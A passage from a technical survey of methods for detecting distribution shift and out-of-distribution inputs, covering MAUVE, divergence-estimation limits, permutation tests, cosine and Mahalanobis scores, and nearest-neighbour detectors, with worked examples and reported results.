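2. Pool the embeddings and sort them into k clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until they settle. The default k is 500.
3. Count what share of each collection falls in each cluster. This gives two histograms, P̃ and Q̃.
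4. Compare each histogram with mixtures of the two, R = λP̃ + (1 − λ)Q̃, for λ between 0 and 1. As with Jensen–Shannon divergence, the mixture keeps every term finite.
5. Plot the points (exp(−cD(Q̃‖R)), exp(−cD(P̃‖R))) and take the area under the curve. The constant c is 5 by default.

The area is the MAUVE score. Treating the mailbox's three categories as clusters gives a score of about 0.80. With c = 1 it would be about 0.99, so a MAUVE score means little without its settings. Rankings are more stable. When Pillutla and colleagues varied k from 100 to 5,000, the scores changed, but their rank correlation with the default scores was at least 0.99. Across eight combinations of model and sampling method, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's judgements of how human-like the text was.

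The 2022 paper compared clustering with nearest-neighbour and classifier-based estimates of the same quantity. All three recovered the expected trends, but the nearest-neighbour and classifier-based estimates were slightly worse at identifying good settings for generating text, so Pillutla and colleagues recommend clustering as the default. The choice of embedding mattered more than the choice of estimator. Embeddings from most large language models worked, as did much simpler word vectors, but a method that compares raw strings did not show the expected trends.

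Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, cluster only the training data, assign each new text to the nearest cluster centre, and compare the histograms of training and new texts using Jensen–Shannon divergence. Because the clusters stay fixed, this week's divergence is comparable with last week's. Using more clusters made the method more sensitive to artificial shifts, but the gains tailed off at between 6 and 10 clusters, far fewer than MAUVE's 500. However, a new kind of text has no cluster of its own. If letters in Icelandic began arriving, the method would assign them to the nearest clusters, and the divergence would change only if this altered the clusters' shares of the texts.

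### How large a divergence samples can certify

Each of these estimators has its own faults, but McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to all of them and to any better estimator. If a guarantee that D(Q‖P) is at least B must hold with high probability whatever P and Q are, then with N samples from P, B will almost never exceed ln N, even if the new distribution Q is known exactly.

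For example, suppose that all the new mail is in Icelandic and that a folder of 1,000 old messages contains no Icelandic. The divergence may well be infinite. But if one in 1,000 of all old messages is Icelandic, of the same kind as the new mail, the divergence is only ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats. The folder can't rule this out, because a random sample of 1,000 old messages would still contain no Icelandic 37 percent of the time.

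The proof generalises the example by replacing P with a mixture, P* = (1 − 1/N)P + (1/N)Q. Since P* is at least Q/N everywhere, the ratio Q/P* never exceeds N, and D(Q‖P*) is at most ln N. A sample of N inputs from P* has at least a 1 in 4 chance of containing nothing from the Q part, in which case it is indistinguishable from a sample from P. Suppose a method reports a lower bound on the divergence that is wrong with probability at most δ. The method can return a value above ln N with probability at most δ when applied to P*, and therefore with probability at most 4δ when applied to P. If the guarantee holds 99 percent of the time, the reported bound is at most ln N in at least 96 percent of samples.

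With a million training examples, one can thus certify at most 13.8 nats, and each further nat requires 2.7 times as many examples. Certifying 260 nats, the value at which the estimate for threes and twos levelled off, would take about 10¹¹³ examples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same logarithmic limit for the usual case, where both distributions are known only from samples.

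The theorem also explains the failure of a popular method. For any bounded function f, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives

D(Q‖P) ≥ E_Q[f(x)] − ln E_P[exp(f(x))]

where E_Q and E_P are averages under Q and P. One can train a neural network as f to make the right-hand side as large as possible. The trouble is in the last term. Very rare training inputs with a high f can dominate the average of exp(f(x)), and a sample will usually miss them, so the estimated bound comes out too high. *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, a 2018 paper that uses this approach, claimed that a moderate number of samples was enough, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in its proof.

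The limit applies only to guarantees that hold without assumptions about the distributions. Someone willing to assume that both are normal, for example, can estimate a large divergence from their means and covariances. McAllester and Stratos also propose an estimator with no guarantee, which takes the difference of two estimated entropies, and argue that it gives useful values for large divergences. The limit also doesn't rule out detecting that a shift exists, which may take only a few dozen inputs.

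### Measures that stay finite without overlap

Some measures compare where the data lie instead of taking the ratio of two probabilities, so they remain finite when the distributions don't overlap. For a single numerical feature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves, which give the share of inputs at or below each value. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a room's temperature varies between 18 and 22 °C and a faulty sensor adds 10 degrees to every reading, the KS distance is 1 and the Wasserstein distance is 10. If the sensor adds 20 degrees, the KS distance is still 1 but the Wasserstein distance is 20. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works for embeddings as well as single features. It uses a kernel, a similarity score that falls from 1 towards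 0 as two points move apart. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the new data, plus the average within the old data, minus twice the average between them. Its computation time grows with the square of the sample size, and its value depends on how quickly the kernel falls with distance.

None of these numbers is proportional to the amount of change under every way of measuring it. Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, studied a software agent trained to control the traffic lights at a junction in Utah. It had learned from simulated traffic between 7 and 8 in the morning, divided into eight groups of movements through the junction. They built test scenarios at increasing KS distances from the training data and added up the absolute changes in the eight groups' shares of traffic. The total change was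 12 percent at a KS distance of 0.02 and only twice that at 0.12, which is six times the distance.

Part of this comes from their definition and their choice of scenarios. Their measure is the largest change in any one share, whereas the standard KS distance is the largest gap between cumulative curves. With eight groups, a largest change of 0.02 limits the total change to at most 0.16. A largest change of 0.12 requires a total of at least 0.24, because increases and decreases must balance. Their smallest shift evidently changed the shares of most groups, while the larger one mainly changed a few. The agent's performance followed their KS distance more steadily. In 91 simulated scenarios with one agent at one junction, each increase of 0.02 in that distance raised travel time by 42 percent on average, while 500 extra vehicles an hour raised it by 76 percent.

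### Telling a shift from sampling noise

A permutation test shows how large a value of any of these measures chance alone can produce:

1. Compute the measure for the old and new data.
2. Pool the two datasets, shuffle them, and deal them back out into groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the measure for the shuffled groups. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original one.

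If there was no shift, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and the original value should be typical of those obtained by shuffling the labels. For example, suppose three old messages are 1, 2 and 3 lines long and three new ones are 7, 8 and 9 lines long. There are 20 ways to split the six messages into an old group and a new group of three each. Only the original split and the same split with the labels swapped give average lengths that differ by 6, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.1. With only three messages in each group, even complete separation is weak evidence of a shift.

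To build a random-split baseline, one takes data known to contain no shift, splits it at random into pairs of samples, computes the measure for each pair, and treats the results as the normal range. Seegmiller and Preum got their MAUVE baseline of 0.96 from 72 such pairs. The samples in each pair must be the same size as those in the real comparison, because the bias and spread of the measure depend on sample size. Pérez-Cruz suggests setting a threshold for the nearest-neighbour estimator in a similar way. That estimator's bias vanishes when the distributions are equal, so one only has to measure its spread.

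Both methods assume that the inputs are independent. Consecutive video frames, or messages from one long conversation, resemble each other more than random inputs do, so a shuffled baseline will make ordinary variation look like a shift. Running many tests also produces false alarms. At a threshold of 0.05, tests on 100 unshifted features will flag about five. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false alarm but makes small shifts harder to detect.

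Large samples cause a different problem, because a test will eventually detect a shift too small to matter. The DataEval documentation describes a test that compares the average error a neural network makes when reconstructing images. To avoid this problem, the test treats batches larger than 75 inputs as if they held only 75, so the average has to move by about 0.2 standard deviations to raise an alarm.

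### An early comparison of tests

*Failing Loudly* was an early systematic study of these tests on images. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton first reduced each image to a few numbers, then ran a statistical test on those numbers. For the reduction, they tried linear projections, trained and untrained autoencoders (networks that compress an image and reconstruct it), the outputs of a classifier trained on the original task, and a domain classifier. They also tried raw pixels, with no reduction. For the test, they used either MMD or a separate KS test on each number with a Bonferroni correction. For the domain classifier, they instead tested whether its accuracy on held-out images was better than chance.

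They applied these methods to MNIST and to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, after altering the test images in ways such as adding noise, rotating them or removing examples of one class. They varied the strength of the shift, the share of images affected and the number of test images, from 10 to 10,000. The share of shifts detected at a significance level of 0.05 was as follows:

| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
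|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, KS tests | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| Raw pixels, KS tests | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Domain classifier | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The class probabilities from an ordinary classifier worked best overall, and anyone monitoring a classifier already has them. Theory had justified this approach only for label shift, but it worked for many other shifts too. Separate KS tests did about as well as MMD, despite the correction. The domain classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer, partly because it needed half of them for training. With class probabilities, 20 images were enough to detect more than half of the large shifts, but small shifts took 10,000.

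The tests also detected a shift between MNIST's original training and test sets, a split most researchers had treated as random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. A separate pixel-by-pixel comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. This shift did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Accuracy also held up on COIL-100, a collection of photographs of objects from all sides, when the classifier was trained on one half of the viewing angles and tested on the other.

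To distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and his co-authors took the images that the domain classifier most confidently identified as new, obtained their correct labels and checked the original classifier's accuracy on them. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images to approximate accuracy on the new data well. However, images chosen for being unusual may be harder than the rest. Most of the shifts were also artificial, so the detection rates are more useful for ranking the methods than for predicting how often they would succeed in practice.

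### KL divergence between activation patterns

In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) applied KL divergence to the internal activations (the numbers a network's units produce for an input) of two language models and two image classifiers. For text, they took 100 sentences from each of six categories and made a 50-bin histogram of each unit's activations in each category. They then computed the KL divergence between categories for each unit and averaged over the units. Hateful and non-hateful tweets had the smallest divergence of any pair, smaller than that between sentences on information security and on the theory of computation. With 50 bins and only 100 sentences per category, chance probably accounts for a good part of these values, so the ranking is more informative than the values themselves.

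The image version scores a single image. Ponde and colleagues averaged the activations just before the final layer over 100 images of a category, then scaled the average to sum to 1 to make what they call a "blueprint". They scaled a new image's activations the same way and computed the KL divergence from the blueprint to the image's pattern, adding a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. This treats the pattern across units as if it were a probability distribution. The score measures how unusual the pattern is but does not estimate D(Q‖P) for the images.

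When the blueprint was made from Indian road images, Turkish road images had consistently higher divergences than other Indian ones in both classifiers. When it was made from sleeping cats, the divergences for sleeping and standing cats were nearly identical. The cat images all came from one collection, but the road images came from two, so differences in cameras or image processing may account for some of the gap. Ponde and colleagues suggest another explanation. The classifiers were trained to name the objects in photographs, which does little to make them separate cats by pose, while roads in the two countries differ in vegetation, vehicles and markings that may already affect the features they use.

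## Cosine similarity and other comparisons with the training data as a whole

The "blueprint" that Ponde and colleagues used replaces a category of training images with one average. Several simpler measures similarly summarise the embeddings of the training data by their average, or by their average and spread, and score new inputs by their distance from that summary. This takes less data and computation than estimating a divergence, but very different datasets can have the same summary.

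### From an input to a cosine score

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u·v is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling either vector would not change this value, because it depends only on the vectors' directions.

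Going from a raw text to a score takes four steps:

1. Choose an encoder. This can be a model built to produce text embeddings, such as S-BERT, or the deployed model itself. In their study of chatbot prompts, Seegmiller and Preum used the language models they were testing, to avoid adding the biases of an outside encoder.
2. Pool the token vectors. A language model produces one vector per token, and averaging those of the final layer gives one embedding for the text. This dilutes local oddities, since 50 strange tokens in a text of 1,000 carry only 5 percent of the weight.
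3. Normalise the embedding by dividing it by its length. The dot product of two normalised embeddings is their cosine similarity.
4. Compare it with the average training embedding, or compare it with many training embeddings and average the results.

The two options in the last step are nearly the same. If ẑ is the normalised new embedding, x̂₁, …, x̂ₘ are the normalised training embeddings and x̄ is their average, then

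(1/m) Σᵢ ẑ·x̂ᵢ = ẑ·x̄ = ‖x̄‖ cos(z, x̄)

Since ‖x̄‖ is the same for every new input, both options rank inputs in the same order. Comparing with many training points adds information only if one keeps the individual similarities, for instance by taking the largest, which leads to nearest-neighbour distance. For normalised vectors, cosine similarity and straight-line distance pick the same neighbours, because the squared distance between u and v is 2 − 2cos(u, v), as Bouhsine (2026) proves in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*.

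To compare two datasets, one can average the embeddings of each and take the cosine between the averages.

### What an average hides

Suppose an encoder for the mailbox puts every letter from a friend at (1, 0) and every newsletter at (0, 1), and the training mail contains equal numbers of both. Advertisements disguised as personal letters then start to arrive, and the encoder puts them all at (0.5, 0.5). The average of the training mail is also (0.5, 0.5), so the cosine between the two averages is 1, which would normally mean no shift. But the cosine between any new message and any training message is only about 0.71.

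Scoring the messages one at a time doesn't help if each score is an average over the training data. A training letter has a cosine of 1 with the other letters and 0 with the newsletters, for an average of 0.5. Each advertisement averages 0.71, so the new messages look more typical of the training data than the training messages do. The example is artificial, but training data often form clusters, and the average of several clusters may lie where there are no data.

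### The Δ-score

Seegmiller and Preum (2023), in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*, turned average similarity into a measure for comparing datasets. They define the depth of a text x in a collection P as

D(x, P) = 2 − (average distance from x to the texts in P)

They mostly use cosine distance, 1 − cos(u, v), which makes the depth 1 plus the average cosine. Deep texts lie near the centre of the collection. The Δ-score is the probability that a random test text Y is at least as deep in the training collection as a random training text X:

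Δ(P, Q) = Pr[D(X, P) ≤ D(Y, P)]

A Δ-score of 0.5 indicates no shift, and lower scores mean that the test texts tend to lie further out. Ties aside, the Δ-score is 1 minus the AUROC of depth when it is used to score single texts.

Their main example compares sentence pairs written by people with pairs that a language model generated for the same task. The score was 0.41, meaning that a generated pair was on average deeper than only 41 percent of the human-written ones. Mechanical rewrites of human sentences, such as swapping subject and object, scored about 0.48. In the later study of chatbot prompts, the average was 0.47 for prompts from other groups of users, 0.44 for prompts from later months and 0.37 for prompts from other places, compared with 0.50 for random splits. A score of 0.37 corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.63, although MAUVE was close to its minimum for the same prompts. Depth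 measures only how close each text is to the centre, so two collections can differ greatly and still have similar depths.

In the mailbox example, every training message has a depth of 1.5 and every advertisement 1.71, so Δ is 1 and the new mail wrongly appears exceptionally typical. Seegmiller and Preum offer a second distance, the chord √(2 − 2cos(u, v)), which is the straight-line distance between the normalised vectors. This gives depths of 1.29 and 1.23, and Δ falls to 0, the strongest possible sign of a shift. The result changes because the square root lowers the depth more for several moderate distances than for a mixture of very short and very long ones. On the real sentence pairs, the two distances gave very similar scores.

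### Mahalanobis distance

Cosine similarity gives equal weight to every direction in which embeddings can differ, but training embeddings usually vary far more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance adjusts for this. If μ is the average training embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together, the distance of an embedding z is

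MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This is a squared distance, though researchers working on OOD detection usually call it the distance. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, it is the sum of the squared deviations from the average, with each deviation measured in standard deviations of its own coordinate. If the training embeddings have a standard deviation of 10 in one coordinate and 1 in another, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 in the first and 25 in the second.

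The formula amounts to fitting a normal distribution to the training embeddings, because the negative log density of z under that distribution is MD(z)/2 plus a constant. A single normal distribution still fails in the mailbox example, where the advertisements are exactly at μ and have a distance of 0. If the training data have class labels, one can instead calculate an average μₖ for each class k, use one covariance matrix for all classes, and measure the distance to the nearest class average. If the embeddings of letters and newsletters scatter around their class averages with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate, the advertisements have a distance of 0.5/0.01 = 50, while the average for training messages is 2.

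Measuring distance from class averages works well for some image classifiers and badly for others that are just as accurate. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined why. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of ordinary images, a detector using the vision transformer SwinV2-B also accepted 58.2 percent of the images in NINCO, a collection from outside the training classes. The lengths of this model's embeddings varied much more than they would under a normal distribution, and short embeddings got small distances whether or not the image was familiar. The detector therefore accepted some very unusual inputs, such as plain black or single-coloured images, which often have short embeddings.

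Müller and Hein fix this by normalising every embedding before computing the averages and the covariance. This cut the share of NINCO images that SwinV2-B accepted to 31.3 percent. Over 44 models and five collections of unfamiliar images, it reduced the average share from 42.5 to 34.9 percent. Three models did not improve, and two of them came from a training recipe that already kept embedding lengths well behaved.

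Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found a smaller benefit on their 12 models, a drop from 37.2 to 36.0 percent. They also tried dividing each embedding by ‖z‖^β, where β = 0 leaves it unchanged and β = 1 normalises it. The best β varied widely between models and test collections. Choosing it for each model from the training data alone brought the average down to 35.3 percent, so most of the remaining errors have little to do with embedding length.

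### Subtracting a background distance

Mahalanobis distance adds up contributions from every direction, including the many in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not differ. Suppose an unfamiliar input is 4 standard deviations from the training average in one direction and ordinary in 400 others. The first direction adds 16 to the squared distance. The others add about 400 in total, but that total has a standard deviation of about 28, which is enough to hide the 16.

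Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed subtracting a second distance, MD₀, which measures how far z lies from a broader set of data:

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

If the broader data have the same average and variance as the training data in the 400 uninformative directions, subtracting the background distance cancels the noise from those directions. In the informative direction, the broader data vary more. If their standard deviation there is four times as large and their average is the same, the background distance in that direction is 1, and subtracting it from 16 leaves 15. The difference between the two distances equals −2 times the logarithm of a likelihood ratio between two normal distributions, plus a constant.

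For a classifier, Ren and colleagues used all the training data without labels as the background and subtracted the distance to it, MD₀, from the distance to each class. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with images from CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar ones. The two sets differed mainly in the 120 directions of highest variance. The other directions made up a large part of the distance but did not help separate the two sets. Subtracting MD₀ removed almost all of that part and raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81.

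Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, extended the idea to text, where there are no classes. They fitted one normal distribution to embeddings of the training texts and another to embeddings of a large, varied collection of web text. A positive RMD means that a text fits the web collection better than the training data. Their two models were a summariser trained on BBC news and an English–French translator. The AUROCs for embeddings of the input texts were as follows:

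| Model and unfamiliar texts | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser: CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Summariser: articles from 38 news publishers | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Summariser: stories from Reddit | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Translator: medical texts | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Translator: the Koran | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Translator: comments from Reddit | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Translator: legal texts | 0.51 | 0.39 |

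The subtraction helped most where the plain distance was weak, and both distances usually beat the models' own perplexity. The legal texts are the exception. Their AUROC of 0.39 means that they looked more like the training data than held-out texts from the training domain did. This result may be right even though the legal texts were labelled OOD, because they shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did.

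The background need not match any particular kind of unfamiliar text. Replacing the translator's background with sentences from another web collection gave very similar results. Ren and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to separate training embeddings from background embeddings, like the domain classifier in the previous section. If the two normal distributions have the same covariance, the quadratic terms in RMD cancel and leave a linear score like that of logistic regression. The regression did even better on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, with an AUROC of 0.997, but it gave news from other publishers much the same scores as casual dialogue. RMD scored the news between the training data and the dialogue, which makes it more useful for measuring how far a text is from the training data.

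Fine-tuning, meaning further training on the task at hand, can make the subtraction unnecessary. In the 2021 experiments, a vision transformer that had not been fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 0.67 with the plain distance and 0.80 with the relative one. After fine-tuning, the figures were 0.94 and 0.93. Janiak and colleagues likewise found the largest gains in models without fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that do not help tell inputs apart. But in a test on bacterial genome sequences, the subtraction still raised the AUROC by 16 points after fine-tuning.

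### Embeddings in a narrow cone

The meaning of a cosine of 0.95 depends on the cosines between unrelated inputs. In many language models, the vectors for words point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. Ethayarajh, in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), measures it by the average cosine between randomly chosen words. A cosine of 0.95 indicates close similarity if that average is 0, but means the two vectors are unusually different if the average is 0.99.

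The degree of crowding varies between models and layers. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting* compared 1,000 random words and found much more crowding in GPT-2 and XLNet than in BERT and ELECTRA. In BERT and XLNet, it increased from layer to layer. A few dimensions can account for most of the crowding. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, and *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate that sum.

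Encoders built for comparing texts can spread embeddings out much more. In Seegmiller and Preum's tests with S-BERT, human-written sentence pairs had a median depth of about 1.04, which implies an average cosine of only 0.04 with the rest of the collection. The same encoder gave a median depth of 1.85, or an average cosine of about 0.85, for a set of stories about the positions of objects, because those stories resemble each other. A threshold for one collection can therefore be useless for another, even with the same encoder.

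Ethayarajh corrects similarity scores by subtracting the average cosine of random word pairs from each one. A score of zero then means that two words are as similar as a random pair, but the subtraction does not change the order of the scores or spread them out.

Centring goes further by subtracting the average training embedding from every embedding before computing cosines. Suppose two texts have the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the training average is (10, 0). The large first coordinate gives them a cosine of 0.98, although they differ in the only coordinate that varies. After centring they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1. The new data should also be centred on the training average, because subtracting its own average would erase any shift in the average. Centring makes the training average zero, which has no direction, so the new embeddings have to be compared with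 individual training points or class averages instead.

Whitening centres the embeddings and rescales them so that the training data have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. This stops a few high-variance coordinates from dominating the cosine. The squared length of a whitened embedding is its Mahalanobis distance, which the cosine discards. For example, the whitened embeddings (1, 1) and (10, 10) have a cosine of 1, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2 and 200. Whitening also magnifies the directions in which the training data vary least, where errors in the estimated variance matter most. With fewer training embeddings than dimensions, the covariance matrix has no inverse unless it is adjusted, for example by adding a small constant to each variance.

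### Cosines that depend on an arbitrary scale

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed that cosines can be arbitrary even when a model's predictions are not. They studied recommender systems that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two embeddings. Suppose two films have the embeddings (2, 1) and (2, −1), and a user has the embedding (1, 1). The predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0.6. Dividing the first coordinate of every film by 4 and multiplying that of every user by 4 changes the films to (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) and the user to (4, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the films is now −0.6.

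Whether training leaves this freedom depends on its objective. If the penalty for complexity applies only to the matrix that combines the two sets of weights, every such rescaling is an equally good solution. In an extreme case, Steck and colleagues could choose a scale that made the cosine between any two different items zero. If the penalty applies to the user and item embeddings separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which do not affect cosines. Even then, the cosines may not reflect real similarity. The proofs cover only linear models, but Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties.

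They suggest either training the model on cosine similarity or converting the embeddings back to the original data space before comparing them. Bouhsine argues for the first option. Normalising after training can't remove the arbitrary scale, because the cosine formula already divides by length. Requiring every item embedding to have length 1 during training usually removes it, because most rescalings would change those lengths. His proof overlooks cases in which stretching one coordinate and shrinking another leaves the lengths unchanged. For example, items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) keep their length if the first coordinate grows by 22 percent and the second shrinks by 29 percent, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. No rescaling can preserve every length when many items point in varied directions. Bouhsine lists CLIP, SimCLR and the sentence-transformers family among the encoders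 that normalise during training.

The problem matters for distribution shift because many detectors take embeddings from the layer before a classifier's final one. That final layer also computes dot products, so multiplying a coordinate of the embedding and dividing the matching weights by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. Such rescaling doesn't affect Mahalanobis distance, because if an invertible matrix A transforms every embedding, the covariance Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and the two changes cancel. Normalising the embeddings first, as Müller and Hein recommend, removes the effect of length but loses this invariance.

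### Differences missing from the embedding

If an encoder gives two inputs the same embedding, no calculation on the embeddings can tell them apart. Centring, whitening and a better distance cannot restore information that the encoder has dropped. This nearly happened with a classifier that Li and colleagues trained without dogs. Its embeddings of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats.

Whether a shift appears can depend on the encoder. Seegmiller and Preum computed the Δ-score for prompts from later months with three language models. It was 0.50 with Llama3-8B, which indicates no shift, but 0.42 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.40 with Qwen2.5-14B. MAUVE was between 0.51 and 0.55 with all three, so Llama's embeddings also reflected the shift, but not as a difference in depth. For prompts from other places or other groups of users, the three models gave similar Δ-scores.

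Subtle changes are especially easy to miss. Evidently AI, which makes monitoring software, added growing numbers of toxic comments, food articles or neutral food reviews to three sets of text and compared the average embeddings before and after. Both cosine and straight-line distance responded less to the neutral reviews than to the other additions. Neutral and positive reviews use much the same vocabulary, and neither of the test's two encoders separated them clearly.

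A stronger encoder may help. In Seegmiller and Preum's 2023 comparison, the encoders with the best results on standard tests of text similarity also gave the lowest Δ-scores for the machine-generated sentence pairs, although one of them had an advantage because it had been trained on those pairs. Using the deployed model as the encoder has a different benefit, since its embeddings contain the information the model uses. But a model can fail because it does not represent a difference, as the classifier did with dogs.

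Evidently AI's procedure can also be used to check an encoder. Before relying on a score, one can mix a known kind of unfamiliar input into ordinary data and see how large its share must be before the score leaves its normal range. If the score does not change even at a large share, a steady score in use is not evidence that this kind of shift is absent.

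## Nearest-neighbour distance to the training data

Nearest-neighbour distance compares each new input with individual training examples instead of their average. It can therefore detect the disguised advertisements in the mailbox example, which lay exactly at the average of the training mail. After normalisation, each advertisement is 0.77 from its closest training message, while new letters and newsletters are at distance 0 from theirs.

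### Scoring an input by its neighbours

The standard version for neural networks comes from Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. It has four steps:

1. Turn every training example into an embedding and divide each embedding by its length. This only has to happen once.
2. Do the same with the new input.
3. Compute the straight-line distance from the new embedding to every training embedding. The score, rₖ, is the k-th smallest of these distances.
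4. Flag the input as OOD if rₖ is above a threshold.

Setting the threshold requires only familiar inputs that were held out of the training set. The threshold is the value of rₖ that 95 percent of these inputs fall below. With 1,000 inputs, this is the 950th smallest score. The inputs have to be held out because a training example is its own nearest neighbour, at distance 0. The detector will then raise a false alarm for about 5 percent of familiar inputs, regardless of how many unfamiliar inputs it detects.

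The choice of k is a compromise. With k = 1, one stray Icelandic message in the training mail can make all Icelandic mail look familiar. With k = 50, new Icelandic messages look unfamiliar even if the training mail includes 20 Icelandic messages, because their 50th neighbour is in another language. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

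### Distance, cosine and density

For normalised vectors, ‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2 − 2cos(u, v). A cosine of 0.98 therefore corresponds to a distance of 0.2, and a cosine of 0.5 to a distance of 1. Because distance falls as cosine rises, scoring inputs by their largest cosine with any training example ranks them exactly as nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1 does.

The distance to the k-th neighbour also gives an estimate of how dense the training data are around an input, as in the nearest-neighbour estimator of KL divergence. The only change is that normalised embeddings with m coordinates lie on the surface of a sphere, which has m − 1 dimensions. With n training points and a constant c that depends only on m, the density is roughly

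p̂(z) = k / (c·n·rₖ^(m−1))

On a circle, m = 2 and c = 2. If the tenth-nearest of 1,000 training points is 0.05 away from an input, the estimated density there is 10/(2 × 1,000 × 0.05) = 0.1. If that point were only 0.01 away, the estimate would be 0.5. Since k, n and c are the same for every input, ranking inputs from smallest to largest rₖ is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest estimated density.

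Sun and colleagues justify the method by arguing that if OOD inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense regions of the training data, a threshold on rₖ gives the same decisions as a threshold on the estimated probability that an input is in-distribution. Real unfamiliar inputs are not spread out so evenly. For example, a new breed of dog will probably be close to the other dogs in the training data.

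The density estimate may also be poor. Its average error is of order (k/n)^(1/(m−1)) + 1/√k, so k has to be large while k/n stays small. In the ImageNet experiment, k was 1,000, n about a million and m 2,048, which makes the first term 0.997, when even k = n would only make it 1. The theory therefore guarantees almost nothing at this size unless the embeddings occupy far fewer dimensions, so the support for the method has to come from experiments.

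### The first results on images

Sun and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour distance with Mahalanobis distance on the same networks, using five collections of unfamiliar images for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. They trained some of the networks in the ordinary way and others with contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of ordinary images, the detectors wrongly accepted the following average shares of the unfamiliar ones:

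| Training data and method | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive training | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 87.4% | 54.7% |
| ImageNet, contrastive training | 63.2% | 38.5% |

The averages combine very different results. With ordinary training on ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour detector accepted 11 percent of close-up pictures of textures but 78 percent of pictures of places.

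Normalising the length of the embeddings was essential. Without it, the contrastive ImageNet detector accepted 61 percentage points more of the unfamiliar images. Ordinary images had longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, so the embeddings of two ordinary images could be far apart even when they pointed in similar directions.

The detector worked almost as well with a random 1 percent of ImageNet and k reduced from 1,000 to 10, accepting 39.2 percent of unfamiliar images instead of 38.5 percent. The difference is small because, under the density formula, dividing both k and n by 100 leaves the expected radius unchanged. Searching the smaller sample also cut the time per image from 10.5 to 7.0 milliseconds, about the same as for a detector that uses only the classifier's output.

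### Text from another domain and new topics in the same one

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, applied the method to RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, without training it further. They measured the distance from each new text to posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups. Seven other collections served as unfamiliar text, including film reviews, image captions and requests to a digital assistant. The AUROC was 1.000 for six of them and 0.988 for the seventh. This was a fairly easy test because these collections also differ from newsgroup posts in length and format.

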